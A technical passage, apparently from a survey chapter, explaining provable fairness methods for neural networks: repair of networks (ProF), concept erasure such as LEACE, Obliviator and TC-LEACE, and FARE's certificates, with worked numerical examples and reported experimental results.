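Ordinary networks almost never pass a fairness check that covers every input. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that of the 25 networks Biswas and Rajan collected, 19 had a counterexample, six were undecided and none was proved fair on every input. Kim and colleagues tested those 25 and seven more, with between 9 and 10,000 hidden neurons, and found counterexamples in all 32. They could still certify between 19% and 99.8% of each network's input space. The largest network took 101 seconds.

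These percentages are shares of all possible inputs. The input space of one German Credit network contains over 435 trillion combinations, most of which no applicant will ever match, so a certificate for 58% of them could cover a much larger or smaller share of the bank's customers.

Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, certify individual records. They tested two networks trained on Adult, with 24 and 50 hidden neurons. When only the protected attribute could change, they certified 89% and 87% of the records they tried. When other features could also vary by 0.10, they certified 22% and 27%, and each record took 99 seconds on the larger network.

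Some of this fall is unavoidable. Suppose a change of sex together with a $100 change in income must never alter a decision. A woman on $40,000 then gets the same decision as a man on $40,100, who gets the same decision as a woman on $40,200, and so on up to any income. If the relaxed condition holds for every feature and every input, the classifier must give everyone the same answer. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by limiting how much the network's output can differ between similar people, which is closer to the original proposal by Dwork and colleagues. Small differences in output can then add up along the chain.

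### Repairing a network with a proof

To correct unfair decisions rather than only find them, Ma and colleagues' method, ProF, changes a trained network until ProF can prove that the decision stays the same throughout the neighbourhood of each applicant in a chosen "repair set".

ProF begins with the network's features, the values that reach the last layer. For each applicant in the repair set, it computes the range of every feature over her neighbourhood and adds up the widths. This total limits how far apart the features of any two members of the neighbourhood can be. Gradient descent then adjusts every layer except the last to shrink the total, while an ordinary training loss on a few hundred examples preserves accuracy. If the total reached zero, everyone in the neighbourhood would have identical features and get the same decision. Gowal and colleagues had found that this kind of training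 can adapt a network until loose interval bounds become tight. But 200 steps of gradient descent don't guarantee identical decisions, so ProF still needs to repair the last layer.

For the last layer, a solver looks for the smallest total change that keeps the computed output range on one side of zero. In the tiny network, a simple version of this repair adds 9/140 to each of the two last-layer weights, raising them from −0.1 to −1/28 (about −0.036). Even at h₁ = h₂ = 14, the output is then 1 − 14/28 − 14/28 = 0. The network now approves every application in the neighbourhood, including the one at (8, 1), whose output is now 0.43.

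This repair changes the weights more than necessary, because it guards against a pair of values that cannot occur. ProF therefore uses symbolic bounds, which are formulas in the inputs instead of fixed numbers. Between −6 and 14, the ReLU function never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, so

h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2 and h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2.

Adding the two inequalities cancels x₂ and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.4x₁ + 8.4. Since x₁ is at most 8, the sum is at most 19.6. A tighter bound allows a smaller repair:

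| Bounds used | Largest h₁ + h₂ | Lowest computed output before repair | Last-layer weights after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | 28 | −1.8 | −0.036 |
| Symbolic bounds | 19.6 | −0.96 | −0.051 |
| Exact values | 16 | −0.6 | −0.0625 |

Symbolic bounds make the solver's problem harder because it must choose the new weights while allowing for the worst possible features, and the output multiplies the two together. A linear program cannot contain a product of two unknowns. ProF avoids this product by using duality, a standard result about linear programs, to replace the search for the worst features with a search for multipliers. For example, the bound of 19.6 comes from adding the two inequalities, each with a multiplier of 1, to x₁ ≤ 8 with a multiplier of 1.4. Any non-negative multipliers that make the variables cancel give a valid bound, and the best multipliers give the exact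 worst case that the symbolic bounds allow. The multipliers multiply only known numbers, so the solver can choose them and the weights together.

For each applicant in the repair set, the network may either approve her whole neighbourhood or deny all of it. ProF represents this remaining choice with a variable that must be 0 or 1, which makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program. Such programs can take exponentially long to solve in the worst case, but the number of 0-or-1 variables depends on the size of the repair set, not the size of the network.

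The soundness theorem has a short proof. Every application in a neighbourhood produces features within the computed bounds. The solver's constraints keep the output on one side of zero for all features within those bounds, so every application in the neighbourhood gets the same decision. This holds for any change that meets the constraints, even if it is not the smallest. A second theorem is that symbolic bounds never require a larger change than separate ranges, because they allow no combination of features that the separate ranges exclude.

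The theorem doesn't cover other inputs, and a repair can create unfairness there. Suppose x₂ can reach 4 in the tiny network. The original network denies everyone with x₂ = 4, whatever their protected attribute. With the repaired weights of −1/28, the network approves an applicant at (0, 4) (output 0.14) and denies one at (8, 4) (output −0.14).

### How far the repairs generalize

Ma and colleagues tested ProF on four data sets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing. Bank Marketing has 45,211 records and is used to predict whether a bank's client will take out a term deposit. The tests covered nine combinations of data set and protected attribute (sex, race or age). Each repair set contained 100 training records. The networks came from the collections of Biswas and Rajan and of Kim and colleagues. Their accuracy suggests that the Adult network has 24 hidden neurons and the German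 Credit network has 50.

An input counts as unfair if changing its protected attribute can change the decision. The comparison included three methods without proofs. Flipping trains the network further on records with the protected attribute changed, CARE finds and adjusts the neurons most responsible for unfairness, and GRFT trains the network to give similar outputs to known unfair pairs.

| Method | Unfair inputs left in repair set | Reduction in unfair inputs, full data sets | Reduction in unfair inputs, input space | Accuracy lost (points) | Time |
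|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 3.56% | 60.91% | 60.27% | 1.81 | about 1 s |
| CARE | 3.33% | 56.99% | 27.24% | 2.37 | 244 s |
| GRFT | 2.78% | 71.44% | 72.67% | 3.32 | about 1 s |
| ProF | 0% | 95.93% | 93.16% | 2.27 | 18 s |

The proof covers only ProF's 0% on the repair set. The 95.93% and 93.16% are relative reductions that measure how well the repair generalizes, the second on 100,000 random inputs. After the repair for sex, the prediction still depends on the sex entry for 0.79% of the Adult records, or about 390 people, compared with about 1,340 before.

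ProF's results were weaker than its average in some cases. On Adult with race as the protected attribute, ProF left 1.48% of records unfair, while GRFT left 0.64%. Ma and colleagues also ran four programs that search for unfair inputs. On average, these found 84% to 95% fewer in ProF's networks than in the originals, but one of them still found 74% as many in the Adult network repaired for race as in the original.

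The bank has two simpler ways to meet the strict form of individual fairness, neither of which is among the three rival methods. It can average over both values of the sex entry, as Arévalo and Oliva do, or enter "man" on every application. Either way works for every input, inside or outside a repair set.

ProF is more useful when other entries may vary as well. In one test on Adult, two people counted as similar if their weekly working hours differed by at most one, whatever their protected attribute. Across six relaxed conditions of this kind, ProF again left no unfair inputs in the repair sets and reduced unfair inputs outside those sets by about 92%.

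These networks are tiny by current standards. NNV3 cannot yet handle attention, the mechanism at the core of language models. *WARP* (2026) extends provable repair to text classifiers that use attention by changing only the layer just before the final one.

### Why proxies and constant classifiers pass

The rule against wives described earlier would pass even a global certificate. The proof doesn't cover the comparison between a wife and a husband with the same finances, because their applications differ in relationship status as well as sex. The bank could add this comparison by letting relationship status vary along with sex. It would have to do the same for every other proxy, and the classifier could then no longer use any legitimate information in those entries.

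*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) looks for proxies by using optimal transport to match each woman with a similar man. In the paper's example, a hiring classifier sees only hair length and work experience, so there is no gender entry to change. In pairs where the classifier hires the man but rejects the woman, the women have much less work experience than the men. Someone who knows the job has to judge whether experience justifies the difference. The method provides evidence for an investigation but does not prove that a classifier is fair.

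A classifier that gives everyone the same answer passes every certificate in this section. Zhang and Sun prove this by setting all of a network's weights to zero, which makes the output constant. Their training method starts with a network that a verifier can certify as fair, usually one with weights close to zero, and applies only updates that provably preserve fairness. Similarly, ProF's solver can always find a repair, because setting the last layer's weights to zero satisfies every constraint. Because the solver looks for the smallest change, it tends to avoid that solution, but it could still return one close to it.

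The networks that ProF repaired on the German Credit data may approve nearly every applicant. Of the 1,000 borrowers in that data set, 700 are good risks, so a classifier that approved everyone would be right about 70% of the time. The networks repaired for sex and for age are both 69.67% accurate, down from 72.67%, and neither sampling nor the four search programs found an unfair input in them. A classifier that approved nearly everyone would get similar results. The bank could check by counting how many applicants the repaired network turns down.

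## Proofs about a model's internal representations

A bank may use one model to turn each application into a representation and then build several products on that representation, such as a loan classifier, a fraud alarm and a tool that sets credit limits. Certifying that sex doesn't influence the decisions would take a separate proof for each product. If the bank instead erases sex from the shared representation, one proof can cover all the products, including future ones.

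The reason is the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Let A be the applicant's sex, Z the edited representation and g any later computation. Then

I(g(Z); A) ≤ I(Z; A),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Computation can rearrange information about sex but cannot create it. If Z reveals nothing about sex, neither does anything computed from Z alone. A fraud alarm that also reads the applicant's surname doesn't meet this condition, because it can learn her sex from the surname.

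The inequality covers all information about sex, in whatever form. Many erasure methods give weaker protection because they remove only the information that linear predictors can use. Later linear computation can't recover that information, but an ordinary neural network layer may be able to convert the remaining nonlinear information about sex into a form that linear predictors can use.

### Equal averages defeat linear predictors

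A linear predictor takes a representation x and returns c + v·x, a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of x. *LEACE* proves that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same mean vector. For the bank, this means the average vector for men must equal the average vector for women.

The theorem uses a convex loss to measure a predictor. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and it is convex if the penalty for the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their penalties (Jensen's inequality). Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.

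Let p(a) be the share of people in group a, μ(a) the group's mean vector and L the loss. If all the group means equal the overall mean μ, then

expected loss = Σ p(a) · E[L(c + v·x, a) | a] ≥ Σ p(a) · L(c + v·μ(a), a) = Σ p(a) · L(c + v·μ, a).

The middle step applies Jensen's inequality within each group, using the fact that a linear predictor's average output equals its output at the average vector. The last expression is the loss of a predictor that always outputs c + v·μ. So for any linear predictor, some constant predictor has a loss at least as low.

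The converse is also short. For entry i of the vector, and an indicator Z(a) that is 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else,

Cov(xᵢ, Z(a)) = p(a) · (E[xᵢ | a] − E[xᵢ]).

The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the group's mean equals the overall mean. If the means differ, some entry has a nonzero covariance with the attribute. A least-squares regression on that entry then has a nonzero slope and a lower squared error than any constant guess. *LEACE* proves the same for cross-entropy.

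An auditor could never try every linear predictor, but this theorem means she only has to compare averages. The theorem also supplied a missing proof for an older method. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) removed the directions in which a representation varies most strongly with the attribute. The theorem implies that this achieves linear guardedness whenever it removes every direction that has nonzero covariance with the attribute. They tested the method on GloVe, a set of vectors that represent English words, using 7,500 words associated with men and 7,500 associated with women. A linear classifier separated the two sets perfectly before the edit and was right 50.2% of the time after it.

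### The smallest edit that equalizes the averages

Many edits make the group means equal. Replacing every vector with zeros does so, but it destroys everything else. LEACE finds the linear edit that moves the vectors the least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − μ).

The formula first whitens the data with the matrix W, which rescales them to have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. Q projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the attribute. The formula removes this projection, then reverses the whitening with W⁺. The same edit is the smallest under every distance that comes from an inner product, so the bank doesn't have to decide which entries matter most.

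*LEACE* gives an example with two-dimensional vectors. The first entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of the applicant's sex. The second entry is the first entry plus 1 for men, and the first entry minus 1 for women.

| Applicant | Original | Whitened | Projected | Unwhitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | (1, 2) | (1, 3)/√5 | (2, 1)/√5 | (1, 1) |
| Woman | (1, 0) | (3, −1)/√5 | (2, 1)/√5 | (1, 1) |
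| Man | (−1, 0) | (−3, 1)/√5 | (−2, −1)/√5 | (−1, −1) |
| Woman | (−1, −2) | (−1, −3)/√5 | (−2, −1)/√5 | (−1, −1) |

The men's mean is (0, 1) and the women's is (0, −1). The covariance matrix of the vectors has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its whitening matrix has rows (3, −1)/√5 and (−1, 2)/√5. If we code men as +1 and women as −1, the covariance of the vectors with sex is (0, 1), which whitening turns into (−1, 2)/√5. Each man's whitened vector has a component of +1 in this direction, and each woman's has −1. The projection removes these components by subtracting (−1, 2)/√5 from each man's whitened vector and adding it to each woman's. Multiplying the results by the inverse of the whitening matrix, with rows (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 3)/√5, gives the last column.

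Both groups now have a mean of (0, 0), and each vector has moved a distance of 1. LEACE removes only the part of the second entry that comes from sex and keeps the part that copies the first entry. The more obvious edit, setting the second entry to zero, also equalizes the means, but it discards that copy too, so the average squared distance is 2 instead of 1.

The edit is small on real representations. *LEACE* reports a test on the collection of biographies, using vectors from BERT, a language model from 2018. After the edit, linear classifiers could not predict a person's gender better than chance. Accuracy at predicting their profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, or to 78.1% when the profession classifier was retrained on the edited vectors. In another test, which targeted each word's part of speech (18 possible values), LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors. An earlier method,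 which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the directions it uses, removed 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still beat the best constant guess.

### What squaring recovers

Suppose the representation is a single number. Half of the men are at −1 and half at +1, and all the women are at 0. Both groups have a mean of 0, so the representation is linearly guarded and LEACE leaves it unchanged. But the square of the number is 1 for every man and 0 for every woman.

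A neural network needs only two ReLU neurons to exploit this. One computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and their sum is 1 for men and 0 for women. The data-processing inequality still holds, because x already contained all the information about sex and the network only converted it into a form that a linear predictor can use.

Even without a further layer, applying a cut-off to the score can reveal a person's sex. A bank that approves everyone above 0.5 would lend to half of the men and none of the women, although both groups have the same average score. If the groups are the same size, guessing "man" above the cut-off and "woman" below it is right 75% of the time. The theorem permits this because the number of wrong guesses is not a convex loss. The theorem guarantees equal average scores, which is weaker than demographic parity for the decisions.

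Shao and colleagues tried nonlinear classifiers on the edited word vectors and concluded that their linear method doesn't remove nonlinear information about gender. They also proposed mapping the vectors into a larger space of nonlinear features, such as squares and products, and performing the linear removal there. This would handle the squaring example, but it protects only against predictors that are linear in the chosen features.

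*LEACE* conjectures that no efficient method can block every nonlinear predictor of an attribute without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form. Finding it would then be as hard as breaking the encryption, and removing it selectively is probably no easier.

### Driving nonlinear dependence towards zero

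The conjecture is about the worst case, and real representations may be easier. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes Obliviator, a method that minimizes a measure of dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the attribute. In the squaring example, the number has no covariance with sex but its square does, so HSIC is positive. For a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are statistically independent.

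The estimate for a sample of n people is trace(KHLH)/n². The matrix K contains the similarity between each pair of people's representations, L contains the similarity between their attributes, and H subtracts averages. The estimate is large when people with similar representations tend to share the attribute.

Obliviator alternates between two steps. It first trains a small neural network to produce a representation that depends less on the attribute but still depends strongly on the original representation and, if available, on the labels of the later task. It then looks for functions of the new representation that have no measured covariance with the attribute and as much as possible with the useful information, and passes these to the next round. It repeats both steps until classifiers trained to predict the attribute do about as well as chance.

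A true HSIC of zero provably means independence, but Obliviator uses an approximate estimate from a sample, and its training isn't guaranteed to reach zero. The evidence for erasure is therefore that the edited representations passed a set of tests. To make these tests demanding, Akbari and colleagues trained ten classifiers of two types on each edited representation and reported the highest accuracy. One of their side experiments shows how much the choice of classifier can matter. After a simpler, single-step erasure, their neural networks predicted the attribute no better than chance, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. The neural networks also reached about 80% when they were trained again on a compressed version of the representation, so the first networks had failed to learn how to use information that was still there.

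The loss of accuracy from erasing an attribute depends heavily on how closely the attribute is tied to the task. Akbari and colleagues erased race, inferred in the data set from the dialect of tweets, and measured how well a classifier could still tell happy tweets from sad ones. The table gives the classifier's accuracy before erasure and once race could be predicted correctly only 55% of the time.

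| Tweets in African-American English (happy / sad) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% / 40% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% / 30% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% / 20% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Erasure barely lowers accuracy when the data are balanced, but with the strongest skew it lowers accuracy by 14.6 points and leaves a classifier not much better than a coin flip. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the true dependence. In a population that really had this skew, some of the loss would be unavoidable, because removing group information from the representation imposes demographic parity on the predictions. If 80% of one group's tweets and 20% of the other's are happy, a prediction that is independent of the group can be right at most 70% of the time, even if the mood of every tweet is known.

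The loss of accuracy from erasing an attribute also depends on the model that produced the representation. On the biographies, when Obliviator could use the profession labels, erasing gender from the vectors of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter language model caused only a mild loss, much smaller than with BERT's vectors. The researchers conclude that the loss partly reflects how a particular model entangles gender with profession, and not only how the two are related in the world.

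### The most that perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much of a representation X can survive if the edited version Z is to be completely independent of the attribute A. The answer is at most H(X|A) bits, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once the attribute is known. Since Z depends on A only through X, and reveals nothing about A by itself,

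I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A).

Suppose there are four equally common vectors. Men have x₁ or x₂, and women have x₃ or x₄. It takes two bits to specify a vector, and one of these is the person's sex, so perfect erasure of sex can keep at most one bit. The map that sends x₁ and x₃ to z₁, and x₂ and x₄ to z₂, keeps exactly one bit. In general, each bit kept beyond H(X|A), which is one bit here, leaks at least one bit about the attribute.

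The paper's erasure maps require strong assumptions. The set of possible vectors must be finite, and no vector may occur in more than one group, so the original vector always identifies the person's sex. To reach the limit, the groups' distributions must also be the same after relabelling. For example, if 70% of men have the vector x₁, 70% of women must share some other vector. Under these conditions, the map is a lookup table that matches each man's vector with an equally common woman's vector, and it provably erases all information about sex while keeping H(X|A) bits.

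When the distributions don't match, the paper switches to a randomized map and states that the limit is out of reach. This is true of maps without randomness, but not in general. Suppose 70% of men have x₁ and 30% have x₂, while women are split evenly between x₃ and x₄. Use three outputs:

| Original vector | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (70% of men) | 5/7 | 2/7 | 0 |
| x₂ (30% of men) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
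| x₃ (50% of women) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ (50% of women) | 0 | 2/5 | 3/5 |

Both sexes now receive z₁, z₂ and z₃ with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, so the output is independent of sex. Anyone who knows the sex can still work out the original vector from the output. The map therefore keeps all of H(X|A), about 0.94 bits. A randomized map with only two equally likely outputs would keep about 0.70 bits.

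A more serious problem is that bits do not measure usefulness. If every applicant in a finite list has a different vector and there are as many men as women, each group's distribution is uniform. Any one-to-one pairing of men with women then satisfies the theorem. The map might give a man with a high income and a woman with heavy debts the same output. A loan classifier that sees only the output would have to treat them alike, even though the map keeps as much information as possible.

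Real representations are vectors of continuous numbers, so a new applicant is unlikely to match any entry in the table. In its tests on real data, the paper estimates each group's distribution from a sample, so the proof of independence applies to the estimated distributions. On synthetic data that met the assumptions, the method reached the theoretical limit. When the researchers erased gender from GloVe vectors and religion from OpenAI's text embeddings, they measured less leakage than with rival methods, and the embeddings kept about as much information as with other nonlinear methods. Because these results are measurements, a stronger predictor might find more leakage.

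### Reconstruction plus independence

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) replaces the lookup table with two neural networks. An encoder turns the original vector x into an edited vector z, and a decoder tries to reconstruct x from z and the person's attribute. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between z and the attribute. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, z doesn't need to contain it, but z must contain everything else the reconstruction requires.

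The two-dimensional example from LEACE shows the ideal outcome. The encoder returns the first entry, z, which is independent of sex. The decoder returns (z, z + 1) for a man and (z, z − 1) for a woman, so it reconstructs every vector exactly.

Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the attribute, then z keeps H(X|A) bits, the most that any independent representation can keep. The proof assumes that the attribute and some independent remainder together determine x, and that x determines both. For a finite set of vectors, this means that the groups share no vectors and their distributions match after relabelling, which is the same condition as for the lookup table. Suppose a vector records only a person's sex and whether they are a nurse, and 10% of men and 50% of women are nurses. No relabelling makes the two distributions match. The natural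 remainder is occupation, which is a proxy for sex, so a representation cannot keep all of it and erase sex.

The theorem assumes that z is independent of the attribute, which already means that nobody can recover the attribute from z. It proves only that perfect reconstruction prevents unnecessary loss of the remaining information. The version for imperfect training also addresses only this loss. If the average squared reconstruction error is at most ε, one can recover the remainder with an average squared error of at most L²ε, where L measures how sensitive the remainder is to small changes in x. This bound is useful because ε is measurable, but it holds whether or not z leaks the attribute. The researchers state that their training procedure isn't guaranteed to reach the ideal conditions.

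The new method had the best measured results of the methods compared. In the biographies, 53.7% of the people are men, so always guessing "man" would be right that often. On BERT's vectors, the new method reduced gender accuracy to about 56% and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At a similar level of gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. On vectors from a small Llama model, the new method kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender was still predictable 63% of the time.

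LEACE reaches 77.3% accuracy on the same kind of data, compared with 74% for the method here, and has a proof that its edit meets its own condition. But that condition doesn't prevent nonlinear predictors from recovering gender. The method here resists those predictors as well, which roughly accounts for its accuracy being three or four points lower, though the experiments used different classifiers and the resistance has been measured but not proved.

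### A bound for every later classifier

A certificate can hold against all predictors if the representation is simple enough. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses an encoder that can return only a limited number of different vectors. The encoder is a decision tree that sorts people by questions such as whether they are older than 24, and everyone who ends up in the same cell of the tree gets the same vector. Later classifiers can't tell people in a cell apart, so they can only choose a decision for each cell.

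The proof brings back Bob, Feldman and colleagues' auditor, who guesses sex from the bank's decisions. If a classifier approves a share p of men and a smaller share q of women, his balanced accuracy, or one minus his balanced error, is ½(p + 1 − q). No classifier can therefore have a larger approval gap than

2 × (balanced accuracy of the best possible Bob) − 1.

Feldman and colleagues could only approximate the best possible Bob. With a finite number of cells, he simply guesses "man" in every cell that contains a larger share of all men than of all women. Suppose there are three cells:

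| Cell | Share of all men | Share of all women | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Bob's balanced accuracy is half the sum of the last column, or 60%, so no classifier can have a gap of more than 20 points. A bank that approves only cell 1 has a gap of exactly 20 points.

In practice, one has to estimate the shares from a sample. Jovanović and colleagues do this in three steps:

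1. They use the training data to bound the overall shares of the two groups.
2. They use separate data to bound the mix of groups in each cell, with an exact confidence interval for proportions.
3. They use a third set of data and Hoeffding's inequality to bound the average over all cells.

The union bound keeps the total probability of an error below 5%. Step 2 has to hold for every cell at once, so more cells make the certificate looser. The tree therefore favours splits that separate people by the outcome of interest and penalizes splits that separate them by the protected attribute.

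The result covers every classifier whose only input is the cells, no matter how many people build one or what they intend. The bank can therefore choose between later classifiers without weakening the guarantee, but not between encoders, because the certificate applies to a single, fixed encoder.

In one test on medical records, with age as the protected attribute, a classifier built on the cells was 79.3% accurate and had a measured gap of 26.2 points. The certificate guaranteed a gap of at most 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same cells, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the first, but none exceeded the bound.

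### What the two proofs cost

FARE and LEACE seem to reduce accuracy by similar amounts, but the figures come from different data sets and measure different things. With FARE, the best accuracy using cells was at most 1.5 points below the best accuracy using the original data. LEACE lowered accuracy by 2 points on the biographies, or 1.2 after retraining. LEACE's figure is the full loss from obtaining its linear guarantee, whereas FARE's 1.5 points come only from sorting people into cells. Getting a low bound reduces accuracy further, because the tree then has to mix the groups within each cell. On census data from the whole United States, a tree with just six cells reduced the measured gap between men and women to half a point, but its accuracy at predicting income was 75.1%, which the researchers describe as a great sacrifice.

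In the squaring example, LEACE would certify the representation without changing it. If FARE used one cell for each of the values −1, 0 and +1, the best possible Bob would always be right, and the certificate would correctly allow a gap of 100 points. To lower the bound, the tree would have to merge cells, which removes the nonlinear trace as well as the linear one. FARE also accounts for sampling error, so its certificate, unlike LEACE's, extends to new people from the same population.

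FARE's bound can be far above the gap an ordinary classifier produces. Jovanović and colleagues reused encoders from the medical data for five new prediction tasks and looked for classifiers with a measured gap of at most 5 points. They found one for every task, but the certificates for the five encoders were 12, 12, 12, 43 and 57 points. A user can build a fair classifier on either of the last two encoders, but has no proof that another user won't build a very unfair one.

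## Where the guarantees for attributes stop

A valid certificate that sex has been erased from a bank's representations may not cover the bank's intended use of them. Suppose the bank sends the edited vectors to a partner that is allowed to use them only to predict who will repay. Once the partner learns who repaid, it can check whether the vectors reveal sex among the repayers or among the defaulters. They might, because LEACE equalizes the average vectors of all men and all women, but not necessarily those of men and women within each group.

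### What the label reveals by itself

When repayment and sex are associated, some inference about sex is unavoidable. Suppose 80% of men and 30% of women repay. Anyone who knows that a customer repaid can guess, without seeing a vector, that the customer is a man. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls this imputation and separates it from conditional leakage, which is the information about sex that the vectors add once the repayment label is known.

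The AUROC, called the AUC in the credit-data example, measures how well such guesses work. It is the probability of ranking a random man above a random woman, with a tie counting as half. A guesser who sees only the repayment label ranks the pair correctly if the man repaid and the woman didn't, which has probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The two labels match with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, and half of that adds 0.19, so the label alone gives an AUROC of 0.75. In general it gives ½ + |β|/2, where β is the difference between the two repayment rates, here 0.5.

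If the vectors add no information beyond the label, no guesser can exceed this ceiling. But an auditor can't conclude that the vectors add nothing just because a guesser stays below the ceiling, since the guesser may still be using information that the label doesn't contain.

### Why the vectors cannot be clean both ways

Ideally, a linear score would separate repayers from defaulters and have the same average for men and women within each of those categories. Let repayers average g₁ and defaulters g₀, whatever their sex. A group in which a share π repays then averages g₀ + π(g₁ − g₀), so

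men's average − women's average = (0.8 − 0.3) × (g₁ − g₀) = β(g₁ − g₀).

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, and the score then has no linear signal about repayment. A representation that keeps such a signal can hide sex from linear predictors across the whole population or within each outcome group, but not both.

Suppose the original score is 1 for repayers and 0 for defaulters, so men average 0.8 and women 0.3. One way to equalize the averages is to lower every man's score by 0.5:

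| | Repaid | Defaulted | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Women | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

Among repayers, every woman now scores higher than every man. The score also separates repayers from defaulters less well than before. A repaying man used to score a full point above a defaulting woman and now scores only half a point above her. If there are as many men as women, 57% of all pairs of a repayer and a defaulter are of this kind. Pairs of a repaying woman and a defaulting man have become easier to rank, but they make up only 6% of the total.

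A stronger eraser doesn't avoid the conflict. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that if the whole representation is independent of sex, any score that still carries information about repayment must depend on sex within at least one outcome. This is the known conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, applied to representations. A representation can reveal sex within outcomes even when repayment and sex are unrelated. Suppose each is an independent fair coin flip, and the representation records only whether the customer is either a repaying man or a defaulting woman. That bit is independent of sex, but a partner who knows whether the customer repaid can work out the customer's sex from it.

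The researchers therefore propose an eraser, TC-LEACE, that instead equalizes the averages of men and women among repayers and among defaulters, and leaves the overall difference that repayment explains. It applies LEACE's formula to two quantities instead of one, so it removes up to two directions and makes the smallest linear edit that meets its condition. The bank needs both labels to fit the edit, but can then apply it to every vector without knowing anyone's sex or outcome.

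### Tests on chest radiographs and faces

The more realistic test used 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The permitted task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

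The table gives AUROCs on new patients, using vectors from a model trained on chest radiographs. For guessing the tube, the researchers trained a linear classifier and a small neural network, then used validation data to choose between them.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the tube from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Guessing the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
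| Detecting a pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passes two common audits. A linear classifier trained and tested on the fitting data gets exactly 0.5, and the attack on new patients gets 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. But given two patients with the same diagnosis, one with a tube and one without, an attacker can still pick out the one with the tube 77% of the time. An auditor who looked only at the first row would also conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more than LEACE, although the two leak about equally among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovers 76% of the accuracy that the linear classifier loses under LEACE.

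An older method subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube from each image that has one, much like lowering every man's score by 0.5. It did worse than no erasure, raising a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube within diagnoses from 0.877 to 0.944.

The second test used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". The researchers chose 85 pairs of labels, treated one label in each pair as the task and the other as the attribute to hide, and repeated the test with four vision models. |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label still reached an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model. Most of the information they used was nonlinear, which LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover. With vectors from CLIP, one of the four models, a linear attacker who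 knew the task label reached 0.579, or 0.619 for the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

TC-LEACE helped mainly in that third, where it removed about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused in comparisons across groups. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement failed the significance test that the researchers had fixed in advance. The case for changing the target of erasure is therefore strong for closely associated labels, but it rests on one medical example and on facial attributes that aren't sensitive. A data owner can find out beforehand whether the choice of target matters, because a formula that uses only the original vectors explained 92% to 96% of the variation in LEACE's cross-group loss across the pairs.

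### Later classifiers with more than two outcomes

The partner may also use the vectors for something the bank didn't expect. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines how much the outcome chosen by a log-linear classifier can reveal about an erased attribute. These classifiers compute one linear score per possible outcome and choose the outcome with the highest score.

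With two outcomes there is a useful bound. Suppose there are as many men as women, and no linear classifier can guess sex from the vectors correctly more than 51% of the time. Guessing sex from a later linear classifier's decisions is itself a linear guess, so it can't be right more than 51% of the time either. By the formula behind FARE's certificate, the approval gap then can't exceed two percentage points. In general, an advantage of ε over chance allows a gap of 2ε. (Ravfogel and colleagues write 4ε because they add the gaps in approvals and denials.)

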